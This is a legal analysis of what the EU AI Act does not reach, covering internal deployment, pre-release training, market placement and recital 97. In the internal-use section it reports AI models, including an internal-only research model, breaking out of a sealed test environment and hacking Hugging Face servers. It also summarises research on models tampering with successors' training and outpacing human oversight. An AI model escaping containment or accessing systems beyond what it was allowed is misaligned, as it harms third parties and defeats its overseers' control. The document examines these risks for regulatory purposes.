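# What the EU AI Act does not reach: internal use, training runs, military AI and released or leaked model weights

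## What the Act regulates and how to test whether it applies

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until 2028. The law sorts AI products into four levels of risk, according to the *AI Act* overview by the European Commission, the EU's executive body. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and the use of apps that generate sexual images of people without their consent, which a 2026 amendment prohibits from 2 December 2026. High-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, must meet detailed requirements. Disclosure duties apply to chatbots and deepfakes, while all other AI systems face almost no duties. When the Commission prepared the law, it expected this last group to make up 85% of all AI systems. A separate chapter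 covers general-purpose AI models, which are large models that can perform a wide range of tasks and that companies build into many products.

The Act follows the pattern of EU product-safety law, which governs toys, lifts and medical devices, and uses many of the same terms, including conformity assessment, CE marking, recall and market surveillance authorities. Product-safety rules apply once a maker supplies its goods. If a lift manufacturer builds a bad prototype in its own test tower, other laws protect the workers there, but the product rules don't apply until it supplies the lift. The AI Act follows the same logic. Article 1, in the marked-up text that the law firm Osborne Clarke published as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists rules for placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them. For general-purpose models, it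 lists only rules for placing them on the market.

That design suits products whose dangers begin with their sale. It fits frontier AI less well, and five activities strain it:

- internal deployment, where a developer uses its own model inside the company, perhaps for months before release or with no release planned
- training a model before release
- military use
- publishing a model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone holding a copy can run and modify
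- the leak or theft of weights that the developer meant to keep

The AI agents that escaped testing in summer 2026 made the first two more than a theoretical worry.

### Models and systems

Almost every dispute about the Act's reach depends on whether the thing in question is a model or a system. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into a variety of downstream products. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. In its FAQ on the Act, the European Commission relies on recital 97 to explain that a model is a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

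Under the Act, OpenAI's GPT models count as models, while ChatGPT, which adds a chat window, accounts, filters and tools to such a model, counts as a system. OpenAI therefore has two sets of duties. For ChatGPT, it must make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine, and it must avoid the banned practices. For the underlying model, it must keep technical documentation and, if the model is in the most demanding class, assess and reduce large-scale risks. The Act has no separate category for AI agents. The Commission's preliminary view is that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is also a system because it has some form of interface, so both sets of rules apply.

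The distinction matters most before release, because the legal triggers differ. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines "placing on the market" as first making a model or system available on the EU market. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. "Putting into service" applies only to systems and means supplying one for first use to a deployer (whoever uses the system under its own authority) or "for own use in the Union".

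Suppose a developer builds a coding assistant on an unreleased model and gives it to its engineers in Dublin. The developer may well have put a system into service, which is the trigger that covers internal use. But this brings few obligations, because an ordinary coding assistant falls into no high-risk class. The duties written for catastrophic risk, such as adversarial testing and protection against theft, apply to models, and the Act has no concept of putting a model into service.

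Recital 97 connects the two. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider integrates it into its own system and then markets that system or puts it into service. Certain purely internal uses are excepted, but not for models with systemic risk. How far this connection can be relied on is disputed, partly because it appears in a recital.

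### What model providers must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties under Article 53, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives in its current wording:

- keep up-to-date technical documentation, including the training and testing process and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request
- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits
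- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training

Providers must also cooperate with the authorities, and those based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before they place a model on the market. The first two duties do not apply to open-source models, unless the model is classed as posing systemic risk.

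That class contains the most capable models: those above a threshold of training compute, by presumption, and any others that the Commission designates. Article 55 adds four duties for their providers:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's "development, the placing on the market, or the use"
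- track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

The word "development" in the second of these gives some basis for arguing that the duty covers the training period. Article 55, which contains the incident duty, is about models, but Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as a malfunction or incident of an AI *system* that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

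Providers of these models must also notify the Commission. The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that they must do so once they know they are developing such a model, which can be before anyone outside the company has used it.

### Which texts bind

Lawyers arguing about the Act's scope cite four kinds of text, and only the articles bind on their own. The recitals are the numbered reasons that precede the articles. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a private guide to the 2026 amendments, gives the usual position that recitals have no binding force by themselves, but authorities and courts read the articles in light of them. A recital can settle what an ambiguous article means, but it is a weak basis for a duty that no article contains. The internal-use rule in recital 97 is therefore less secure than it looks, because the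 Article 3 definition of placing on the market does not repeat it.

The Commission sets out its reading of the Act in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, describes them as non-binding but says the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A company that departs from the Guidelines breaks no law by doing so, but it should expect to defend its own reading, ultimately before the Court of Justice, which can reject the Commission's.

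The Code of Practice, also from 2025, is voluntary. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a provider may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard, an official European technical standard, is available. Following such a standard creates a presumption of conformity, but recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes explicit that following the Code does not. That regulation also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. Articles 53 and 55 still mention an "approved" code, but recital 41 treats the Commission's assessment that a code is adequate as sufficient. Providers that do not sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". Commitments in the Code that go further than the articles therefore do not bind companies that never signed it. A signatory that ignores such a commitment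 loses its easiest way of proving compliance, but that is not the same as breaking the Act. The Code still matters in practice because most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the European Commission.

### Dates, and what the 2026 amendment changed

Under *Article 113*, the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, but the article on fines did not take effect then. The Commission's power to enforce model providers' duties began a year later, on 2 August 2026. It exercises this power through the AI Office, the department that supervises these models and is legally part of the Commission. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent infringement (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

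| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Scope, definitions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement against model providers; most transparency duties for systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses, such as recruitment |
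| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Regulation 2026/1744, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI or simply the Omnibus, postponed the last two dates. It took effect on 27 July 2026. Until December 2027, even a company that has clearly put a high-risk system into service does not have to meet any of the detailed high-risk requirements.

The Omnibus changed very little about the Act's scope. It replaced Article 2(2), on certain regulated products, and Article 2(7), on data protection, and added Article 2(13), on overlaps with product law. In Article 3 it rewrote the definition of "safety component" and added two definitions of company size. In Chapter V, on general-purpose models, it changed only Article 56(6), on how the Commission assesses codes of practice. The definitions of provider, placing on the market, putting into service and general-purpose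 model have not changed since 2024, and neither have the exclusions for research, testing and military use. Legal commentary on those provisions from 2024 or 2025 therefore still applies to the law in force.

The new Article 75(1) also affects internal use. It makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems built on a model from the same company or group, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure and regulated products. The Office also supervises the company as a user of its own system, and may inspect business premises in the EU. A developer that runs its own tools on its own model in Europe will therefore usually answer to the AI Office for both the tools and the model.

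### The order of questions

Six questions decide whether a given activity falls under the Act. The order matters, since each answer narrows the next.

1. **Is it a model or a system?** Often it is both, and then the remaining questions need separate answers for each.
2. **Who is the provider?** Under Article 3(3) this is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, *and* places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. The market event is part of the definition. Read literally, a laboratory that has done neither is not yet a provider at all.
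3. **Which trigger has occurred?** For a model the only candidate is placing on the market. For a system it can also be putting into service, and some duties attach to use.
4. **What is the link to the EU?** The provider's own location is irrelevant. A model needs supply on the EU market. A system can also come within the Act because its deployer is in the EU, or because someone uses its output there.
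5. **Does an exclusion apply?** Article 2(6) exempts models and systems made and put into service solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before release. The military exclusion in Article 2(3) refers to systems and does not mention models.
6. **Which duty follows, and does it apply yet?** The class of the model or system decides the first half, and the table of dates the second.

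The sequence is easy to apply when an American company offers subscribers in France a chatbot built on its own newest model. The chatbot is the system, and the company is the provider of both the system and the model. It has placed the chatbot on the market, and recital 97 treats the model as placed on the market too. The link to the EU is that the subscribers are in France, and no exclusion covers a commercial release. Article 53 therefore applies to the model, as does Article 55 if it is a systemic-risk model, and the transparency rules apply to the chatbot.

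Each of the five difficult activities departs from that case at a different point. With internal deployment, it is unclear whether the Act is triggered, because the company has supplied nothing to anyone outside. For training before release, the obstacles are the exclusion for development work and the literal definition of a provider. A military system may meet every other condition and still be excluded at the fifth question. Publishing weights for European users in the course of a commercial activity counts as placing a model on the market, but the last question is difficult because a duty to mitigate risk is hard to perform on copies that strangers hold. When weights leak, the second question is hard to answer, because the developer may never have placed the model on the market and the person now running it did not develop it.

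## Deciding whether a model has been placed on the EU market

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 depend on someone placing the model on the EU market. Articles 3(9) and 3(10) together set the test, and every element must be present. Someone must *supply* the model to the *Union market* for the *first* time, as part of a *commercial activity*, so that others can *distribute or use* it there. The model itself may be *free of charge*. The Act leaves most of these terms undefined.

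Lawyers fill the gaps with the European Commission's *Blue Guide*, a 2022 notice on how to apply EU product law. It predates the Act and does not bind the courts, but the Commission wrote in it that its definitions may help with other product laws that rely on the same concepts. The European Commission (2025) refers readers to it in the Guidelines for the meaning of placing on the market. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary, also uses it to interpret "use" and "commercial activity". Its definitions sometimes fit models only loosely, because the Commission had manufactured objects in mind, and a model may never leave its developer's servers.

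### The elements of the definition

For a product to be supplied, the European Commission requires an offer or agreement, written or verbal, between at least two persons to transfer ownership, possession or some other right in it. The product need not physically change hands, and a loan, hire or gift counts as much as a sale. Access through an API (an application programming interface, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers) most resembles hire, because the customer uses the model without holding a copy. A company's use of its own model is hard to treat as supply, mainly because there is no second party.

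A product must also be finished before it can be placed on the market. Under the Blue Guide, an offer made before the end of manufacture does not count as placing, and neither does handing over pre-production units for testing. If a developer signs a contract in March for access to a model that finishes training in July, the contract does not place the model on the market in March. The end of manufacture is hard to date for software, because developers keep fine-tuning their models after release. But it is difficult to argue that a model is a prototype when customers already rely on it for daily work, even if its developer calls it a preview.

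The Commission treats a product sold online from outside the EU as made available, and therefore open to checks by authorities, as soon as the seller aims an offer at EU users. It treats the product as placed on the market only when an EU customer orders a finished product and the seller confirms the order. For an API, the nearest equivalent to that confirmation is probably the developer's acceptance of its first European account.

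"First" has a different meaning for a lift than for a model. Each lift is placed on the market separately, so a lift built after a rule change must meet the new rules even if its design is old. A model has no individual units, and in the Guidelines the European Commission treats it as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run through everything its provider later does to it. Launching a mobile app a year after the API therefore does not place the model on the market a second time. The date of first supply can affect the compliance deadline. A model that reached European customers in July 2025 has until August 2027 to comply, and on the Commission's reading, later fine-tuning by the same provider should not change that.

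The geographic element causes most of the practical difficulty. An online offer counts if the seller targets end users in the EU, and the European Commission lists delivery areas, site languages and payment options as signs of this. It is not enough that Europeans can open the website. The law firm Noerr notes that the Commission defines an end user as a person or company resident or established in the Union, which includes professionals as well as consumers. A product bought abroad and brought home for personal use does not count as placed on the market, so an American subscriber who opens a chatbot on holiday in Rome should not bring the model onto the EU market.

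Exports are less clear. Under the Blue Guide, supplying a component to a European manufacturer does not count as making it available if the aim is to export the finished product. A Polish company that builds an assistant on an American model solely for customers in Brazil might cite that rule. The European Commission's Guidelines mention no such exception. Under them, a model is placed on the EU market once its developer first makes it available to a downstream company in the EU. The Polish engineers would also be using the model in Poland while they build the assistant. The American developer would therefore be taking a risk by relying on the export rule.

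Commercial activity means supply in a business-related context. A non-profit's supply can qualify, depending on how regular it is, what the product is and what the non-profit intends. Occasional supply by charities and hobbyists normally does not. Supply can be commercial even when it is free, as when a company gives a model away to win over developers. Providers of systemic-risk models will rarely be able to argue that their supply is non-commercial, because hobbyists do not train models using 10^25 operations. A publicly funded university consortium is a harder case. Pistillo reads "commercial activity" more broadly, to include supply for use in the provider's own business, but that reading matters only for internal use.

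### The routes to the market

The European Commission's Guidelines give nine examples of placing a model on the market. Eight concern release to outsiders, and they cover nearly every way companies now distribute models.

In four of the nine examples, a copy of the model leaves the developer: through a software library, as a download from a public repository, on a physical medium, or by installation on a customer's own servers. In three others, the weights can stay under the developer's control because customers reach the model through an API, a cloud computing service or a chatbot on a website. A mobile app, the eighth example, can work either way. Whether a model has been placed on the market therefore doesn't depend on who holds the weights, although that greatly affects what a provider can do afterwards. The ninth example concerns certain internal processes and raises separate problems.

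Each of the eight external examples on the list describes a model that the developer has made available "on the Union market". A developer that finds "API" on the list, for example, still has to work out whether its own API is on that market. The Commission also asks for a case-by-case assessment of every example.

The provider is usually easy to identify. If a developer uploads its model to someone else's repository, the developer is the provider, not the host. If a contractor trains a model for a client and the client releases it, the client is the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator but sometimes the consortium itself.

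### Excluding the EU

A developer can stay outside the model rules by not supplying its model in the EU, or stay outside them temporarily by launching there later. If a company releases a model in the United States in May and in Europe in September, it does not place the model on the EU market until September.

The harder problem is a customer who brings the model in. Suppose the developer supplies a software company, which the Act calls a downstream provider, and that company builds the model into a product and sells the product in the EU. The software company is then the provider of the product, which is an AI system. Who counts as provider of the model depends, in the European Commission's reading, on two facts:

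| Where the developer first supplied the software company | Did the developer clearly exclude the EU? | Provider of the model |
|---|---|---|
| In the EU | Does not arise | Developer |
| Outside the EU | No | Developer |
| Outside the EU | Yes | Software company |

The exclusion must be "clear and unequivocal" and cover distributing the model on the EU market, using it there, and integrating it into systems meant for that market. The Commission doesn't prescribe any wording, but a licence that names the EU and forbids all three should satisfy the test. A licence with no stated exclusion does not. A standard clause that makes customers responsible for obeying local law probably doesn't either, since it implies that they may use the model in Europe. A developer whose sales staff help a customer launch in Germany would also struggle to rely on a ban in its terms.

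In the situation described in the last row of the table, the software company would have to meet the Article 53 duties for a model whose training it never saw. If the model is above the systemic-risk threshold, the company would also have to notify the Commission and give an estimate of the training compute to two significant figures. In practice it would need the developer's cooperation, and a developer that has just excluded the EU has little reason to help. The sensible course is to switch to another model or get the developer to drop the exclusion before selling anything in Europe.

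The Commission's scheme is open to legal challenge. Article 3(3) requires a provider to have developed the model or had it developed, and a software company that licenses a finished model has done neither. The middle row is also vulnerable because the developer may never have dealt with anyone in Europe. The Commission justifies the scheme by saying that every general-purpose model used in the Union should comply with the Act. The Court of Justice could accept that purpose or hold that the definition does not cover these cases, but companies should expect the AI Office to apply the table.

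### When only the output reaches the EU

The Act can apply even when neither the model nor the product built on it enters the EU. *Article 2*, paragraph 1(c), covers providers and deployers in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". The European Commission's *Recital 22* page explains that lawmakers wanted to prevent circumvention. Their example is a European company that hires a foreign contractor, which runs a high-risk AI system abroad on data from Europe and sends back the results. Without the output rule, a bank in Milan could have its loan applicants scored in another country and avoid the requirements that would apply to the same software in Milan.

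The article covers output that *is used* in the Union, while the recital refers to output *intended to be used* there. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024), a commentary from the law firm White & Case, calls the difference slight but material. If an American recruiter ranks candidates for a client in Chicago, and the client forwards the ranking to its Dublin office without telling the recruiter, the recruiter falls under the Act on the article's wording but not on the recital's. The article is the binding text, but a court could use the recital to exempt companies that could not have known where their output would go.

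Paragraph 1(c) mentions only AI systems. The recital doesn't explicitly say why models are left out, but its example suggests that lawmakers were worried about particular decisions affecting people in Europe. The Act regulates such decisions through the system that makes them and the deployer who runs it, and a model has no deployer in the Act's terms. To prevent circumvention involving models, the Commission relies on the integration rule, under which a model counts as having entered the EU once a product containing it does.

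That leaves a gap when only a model's output enters the EU. A developer could run a powerful unreleased model in California, sell its research reports to clients in Munich, and keep the model off the EU market. The system that produced the reports may fall under paragraph 1(c), but that paragraph does not impose the duties to evaluate the model, secure it and reduce its systemic risks. Recital 97 applies the model duties when a provider builds its model into its own system, but it does not obviously close the gap. It requires that the provider market the system or put it into service, while paragraph 1(c) is meant for systems that nobody has marketed or put into service in the EU.

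The output rule also shows the limits of reading the Act's definitions literally. A literal reading of "provider" excludes a foreign company whose system never enters the Union, so paragraph 1(c) would cover no providers. A court is unlikely to accept a reading that leaves half the provision without effect. Anyone who wants to loosen the definition of provider elsewhere in the Act may be able to use the same argument.

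### Case one: an API closed to Europeans

An American developer that sells access to its newest model through an API has not placed the model on the EU market if its terms exclude the EU, it blocks European internet addresses, and it rejects European billing details. This is still true if a programmer in Lyon gets around the block with a virtual private network, which disguises her location, because the developer has not aimed its offer at her.

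A developer's sales records matter more than its block on European users in deciding whether it has placed a model on the EU market. If its invoices show a steady group of companies with European addresses, it is supplying the EU regardless of its terms. A developer is also supplying the EU if it closes its own API to Europeans but lets a cloud company sell them the same model.

The more common mistake is to block European users without also excluding products sold in Europe that use the model. A software company in Toronto can call the API from a server in Virginia, which the block doesn't cover, and sell the finished product in Spain. If the terms exclude only European users, the developer may not have excluded integration clearly enough, in which case it becomes the provider of a model on the EU market even though its customer is Canadian.

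Some of these errors are easy to spot from outside, since anyone in Brussels can try to open an account. Invoices and server logs are much harder to see, so an outsider would need an inquiry by the authorities or a leak. Under the Guidelines, if a provider fails to notify the European Commission of a systemic-risk model, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider. The provider's duties then run from the moment the model met the conditions for systemic risk, which may be long before anyone found out.

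### Case two: a model for selected partners

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. A restricted release like this can still count as placing a model on the market, because Article 3(10) does not require an offer to the public and an agreement with one customer is enough.

If one partner is a bank in Frankfurt that uses such a model to look for flaws in its own software, the developer has placed the model on the market, even if the bank pays nothing. It has supplied a finished model to a company in the EU, for use there, in a business context. The developer's best counter-argument is that the bank is testing an unfinished model, since the Blue Guide would treat such testing as part of manufacture. Whether that argument holds depends on the contract and the work the bank actually does. It has some force if the bank's task is to report on the model's faults,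 but if the bank is using the model to repair its own systems, the bank is a user.

Suppose every partner is American. The developer has then supplied the model to nobody established in the EU, and the usual answer is that it has not placed the model on the EU market. Two facts could change that answer. A partner may have engineers in Dublin who use the model under the parent company's agreement, in which case the developer has arguably supplied it for use in the EU. The agreement should state which offices may have access, and the developer should check its logs against the agreement. A partner could also build the model into a product for European customers, and then the table above applies again.

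The model is not placed on the EU market, however, if the American partner uses it to find a flaw, repairs its own software and ships the repaired version to Europe, because the customers receive the result of the model's work but no access to the model. The output rule might cover the system that the partner used, but few duties would follow, since a tool for finding bugs is not normally high-risk.

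Mistakes in this case could stay hidden for a long time, because there is no public sign-up page to test and partners often owe confidentiality. An announcement that names a European partner would reveal the mistake. Otherwise, detection depends largely on the people involved or on the scientific panel, a group of experts whose formal alert can lead the Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk.

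### Case three: an American model inside another company's product

If a Canadian company builds a legal research assistant on an American developer's model and sells it to law firms in Madrid, the Canadian company is the provider of the assistant. The model enters the EU market with the assistant, even though the developer signed its only contract in North America.

The answer here depends on the contract between the two companies as it stood when the assistant first went on sale in Madrid. If the contract has no terms about Europe, the developer is the provider of the model. If it clearly bars European use and integration, the Canadian company is the provider. Not knowing about the Madrid sales is no defence for the developer, because the Commission's test is whether it excluded the EU. If the software company had been based in Lisbon and the developer had supplied the model to it there,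 the developer would have placed the model on the market with that first supply, before the assistant had any customers.

An error is most likely to surface in this case, because the assistant is sold openly and its maker may well advertise which model it uses. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model's provider must actively give documentation to companies that build on the model. A software company that receives none therefore has reason to ask why. If Europeans can buy a product built on a model whose provider has published no summary of the training content, a competitor, a journalist or an author looking for their own books in the training data can notice the omission without access to anyone's files.

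## Deciding whether a company's internal use is covered

The ninth example on the Commission's list of ways to place a model on the market is a developer using its own model for its own work. Lawyers disagree about when that use alone triggers the Act's duties for models. The question matters more for AI than for most products, because AI laboratories often keep their best model to themselves, at least for a while, and other manufacturers rarely do this with their best product.

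### What laboratories do with unreleased models

Pistillo collects examples from the laboratories' own documents. In the 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had given staff several versions during late-stage training, and that more of them used the model over time. It also used versions of Opus 4.7 "substantially" inside the company before releasing it the same year. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI mentions using a version internally before it was final. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reported in May 2026 that the companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of the public ones. The delay can be longer, as with GPT-4, which OpenAI had in-house for six months before the public could use it.

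Some internal use is office work for legal or personnel departments. Researchers worry more about laboratories that use their models to build the next ones. Anthropic staff wrote in 2026 that the company uses Claude models to help develop future ones. Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had improved the efficiency of Google's data centres, its chip design and the training of the models that AlphaEvolve runs on.

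Two reports from 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* by Charlotte Stix and colleagues and *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* by Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney, describe the risks of internal use. The central worry is a feedback loop. A laboratory uses its best model to help develop a successor, the successor does the same work faster, and capabilities may soon grow too quickly for the staff to understand, audit or control the result. To do this work well, a model may need access to the company's code, its computing power and even the tools that monitor it. Giving it more autonomy speeds up the work but reduces human oversight.

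Stix and colleagues also consider a company that gains great power this way without outsiders noticing. Acharya and Delaney pay more attention to security, including the risks that someone steals the unreleased model or that a model tampers with its successor's training. All these harms could happen before release, so a law that applies only from release would come too late.

OpenAI disclosed a milder example on 21 July 2026, according to *AI Briefing*, a newsletter from the law firm Faegre Drinker. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked into servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) uses this finding to ask whether the AI Act applies to such models.

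### The case for coverage

California's SB 53 expressly mentions internal use, but the AI Act does not, so any argument that the Act covers it has to rely on the Act's general definitions. Pistillo makes this argument in the most detail, and Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises an earlier version of it.

The argument that the Act covers internal use is strongest for AI systems. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", and the Act's definition of an AI system does not distinguish between use by a company's staff and use by its customers. The system must also have an intended purpose, but a developer can intend a tool for its own engineers. A company that makes an internal assistant available to its Paris office has therefore put a system into service. It is hard to see what "for own use" would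 mean otherwise.

Two other provisions could also bring internal use under the Act. It covers deployers in the EU wherever the system comes from, and Pistillo suggests that individual technical staff might qualify as deployers. The employer seems more likely to be the deployer, since an engineer normally uses a work tool under the company's authority, not her own. The output rule could apply if a foreign laboratory runs a research system abroad and sends the results to staff in the EU who use them.

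On these arguments, the Act covers the system, but as in the coding assistant example, this creates few duties. The duties on large-scale risk apply only once the developer has placed a model on the market.

Pistillo offers two arguments that the Act covers internal use. The first is that "placing on the market" can be read broadly enough to include a company's use of a model in its own business. The definition requires supply in the course of a commercial activity, and the EU's 2023 deforestation regulation defines that phrase to include use in a trader's own business. On this reading, a developer that gives its staff a model for commercial work has placed it on the market.

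Pistillo has doubts about this reading. It stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service. Lawmakers also wrote "on the Union market" in one definition and "in the Union" in the other, which suggests they meant different things. The comparison with the deforestation regulation can also count against this reading, because the drafters of that regulation explicitly mentioned own business use and the drafters of the AI Act did not.

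The more persuasive route goes through the system:

1. A company rarely uses a bare model. To do useful work, the model needs an interface, tools and access to files or computing power, and together these make an AI system.
2. When the company gives that system to its own staff in the EU, it puts the system into service.
3. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.
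4. The model duties therefore apply.

AlphaEvolve meets the first step because it is a system that combines Gemini models with software that lets them write and test code. A model that nobody has yet built into a system would stay outside the Act, but Pistillo considers this gap small because companies usually build the system before they release the model.

Pistillo also argues that it would be odd for the Act to cover internal systems built on narrow models but not those built on more capable general-purpose models. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a system built on a general-purpose model is still an AI system even if the model duties don't apply. The opposing reading would remove only the duties in Articles 53 and 55, although those are the ones that matter for the dangers Stix and colleagues describe.

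### Recital 97, sentence by sentence

The route through the system depends on the AI Act's *Recital 97*. Five of its sentences are relevant to internal use. Some support the view that it is covered, and others weigh against it.

As a general rule, the duties of model providers should apply "once" the models are on the market. This helps developers by confirming that building a powerful model is not enough to trigger the duties.

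Under the **integration rule**, if a provider integrates its own model into its own system and markets that system or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The duties should then "continue to apply". The rule must cover some models that were not already on the market, because a model that was already there would not need to be "considered" placed there. A developer can argue against this reading that "continue" makes sense only for a model that was already on the market.

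The model duties should "in any case" not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons. Lawmakers would have had little reason to write this exemption unless they thought internal use could otherwise trigger the duties.

The Act does not define "essential". A model that summarises meeting notes is clearly not essential to the company's products, but one that filters dangerous requests out of a public chatbot probably is, if the company would not run the chatbot without it. Software development falls in between. A laboratory could write its code without the model, only more slowly, which suggests the model is useful but not essential. That argument weakens as staff come to rely on the model for most of their code, and it is weaker still if the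 internal model produces the training data for the next commercial one.

General-purpose models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Because this sentence comes directly after the exemption for internal use, it is most naturally read as denying that exemption to the most capable models. A developer would argue that "relevant" limits the sentence to duties that some other rule has already triggered, so a model must still be on the market for the obligations to apply, despite the word "always".

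The developer's best argument may be the research exception. Under the recital, the definition of a general-purpose model should exclude any model that its developer has not yet placed on the market and uses for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. Article 3(63) contains nearly the same exception, so the argument does not depend on the recital alone. A model outside that definition cannot be a systemic-risk model either, so the "always" wording for systemic-risk models would not apply to it.

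One reply is that the research carve-out ends when the model is placed on the market, which under the integration rule can happen as soon as staff in the EU begin using a system built on it. Another is that the carve-out may cover only research *on* a model, not research that the model carries out. Only the recital uses the word "sole", but if a court follows it, a model that also drafts contracts for the legal department would lose the carve-out. The separate research exclusions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) raise similar questions.

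### What the Commission has said

The European Commission's explanations differ on systemic-risk models. Its questions and answers of December 2024 listed three conditions for the internal-use exemption. The use must be purely internal and not essential to a product or service for others, it must not affect the rights of natural persons, and the model must not be a systemic-risk model. An update in spring 2025 kept all three. On this reading, a laboratory that builds a systemic-risk model into an internal system and puts that system into service in the EU must meet the Act's obligations for the model, even if the use is trivial.

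The Guidelines followed in July 2025. In its FAQ on them, the European Commission says that a developer also places a model on the market by using it in its own internal work, if that work is essential to a product or service it offers to others or affects the rights of natural persons in the Union. The passage does not mention systemic-risk models.

| Text | Internal use that is essential to a product or affects people's rights | Other internal use of a systemic-risk model |
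|---|---|---|
| Recital 97 | Exemption does not apply | "Always" subject to the relevant duties |
| Questions and answers, December 2024 | On the market once the model is in a system put into service | On the market on the same condition |
| FAQ on the Guidelines, 2025 | On the market | Not mentioned |

The Commission may have changed its position, but the texts do not prove it. The Guidelines give examples of placing on the market without presenting them as a complete list, so leaving out one kind of internal use does not exempt it. A company that relied on the omission would be assuming that the Commission had dropped its earlier position without announcing it. If that assumption were wrong, the company could still cite the newer wording to argue that any infringement was unintentional, but the Commission can also fine for negligence.

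The later wording goes further in another respect. Under the 2024 text, the developer must have put a system into service, whereas under the 2025 FAQ, using a model for certain internal processes is enough. This could matter for a model that runs in an automated pipeline with no chat window or human user, because a company might deny that the pipeline is a system in service.

### Objections

#### A recital cannot create a duty

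The developer's main objection is that the integration rule appears only in a recital, not in an article. Pistillo cites *Casa Fleischhandels*, a 1989 judgment of the Court of Justice, to show that a recital can guide the reading of an article. The Court held that a recital may cast light on a legal rule, but added in the same sentence that a recital cannot itself be such a rule. Pistillo also cites a series of judgments, including *Secab* from 2026, to argue that a recital cannot override the articles, and uses this argument to reject a broad research exemption suggested by another recital. A developer could use the same judgments against the integration rule.

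The AI Office would answer that the recital only explains an unclear definition. That answer depends on whether "supply" in Article 3(10) can include supply to oneself. The Blue Guide suggests that it can't, because it requires at least two persons. But the Act defines putting into service as supply to a deployer "or for own use", so supply under the Act does not always need a second party. The developer has a good reply here too, which is that lawmakers mentioned own use in that definition, which applies to systems, but left it out of Article 3(10), which governs models.

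The objection can also hurt developers, because the exemption for purely internal processes, too, appears only in Recital 97. A company that persuades a court to disregard the recital loses the exemption and must win on the definitions alone. It might well win that way, but a company with modest internal uses is probably safer accepting the recital and claiming the exemption.

#### Lawmakers left models out of "putting into service"

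In Articles 1 and 2(1)(a), the only activity lawmakers mentioned for general-purpose models is placing them on the market. They could have added a few words if they had wanted internal use of a model to count. Pistillo cautiously suggests that they may have seen no need to, because a model in use is normally part of a system.

Some of the duties also look strange for a secret model. Article 53 would require the developer to publish a summary of the training content of a model it may not have announced, and to prepare documentation for companies that will never build on it. This supports the view that lawmakers were thinking of models on sale. The Article 55 duties fit internal use much better, because a laboratory can test an internal model, protect it from theft and report its accidents just as it would for a public one.

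#### The use may take place outside the EU

Even if a court accepted every step of Pistillo's argument, the Act would cover a company's internal use only if that use had a link to Europe. The leading American laboratories can do most of their internal work in the United States, so whether the Act covers that work may depend on which of their offices have access to a model.

Pistillo notes that the meaning of "in the Union" remains unclear. An engineer in Munich who sends requests to a server in Oregon is presumably using the system in Munich. The place of use is less obvious when managers in San Francisco start a group of AI agents that work for weeks in a Finnish data centre. A court could consider where the people who benefit from the work are, or where the system acts. A cautious company would assume that running agents on European servers counts as use in the Union.

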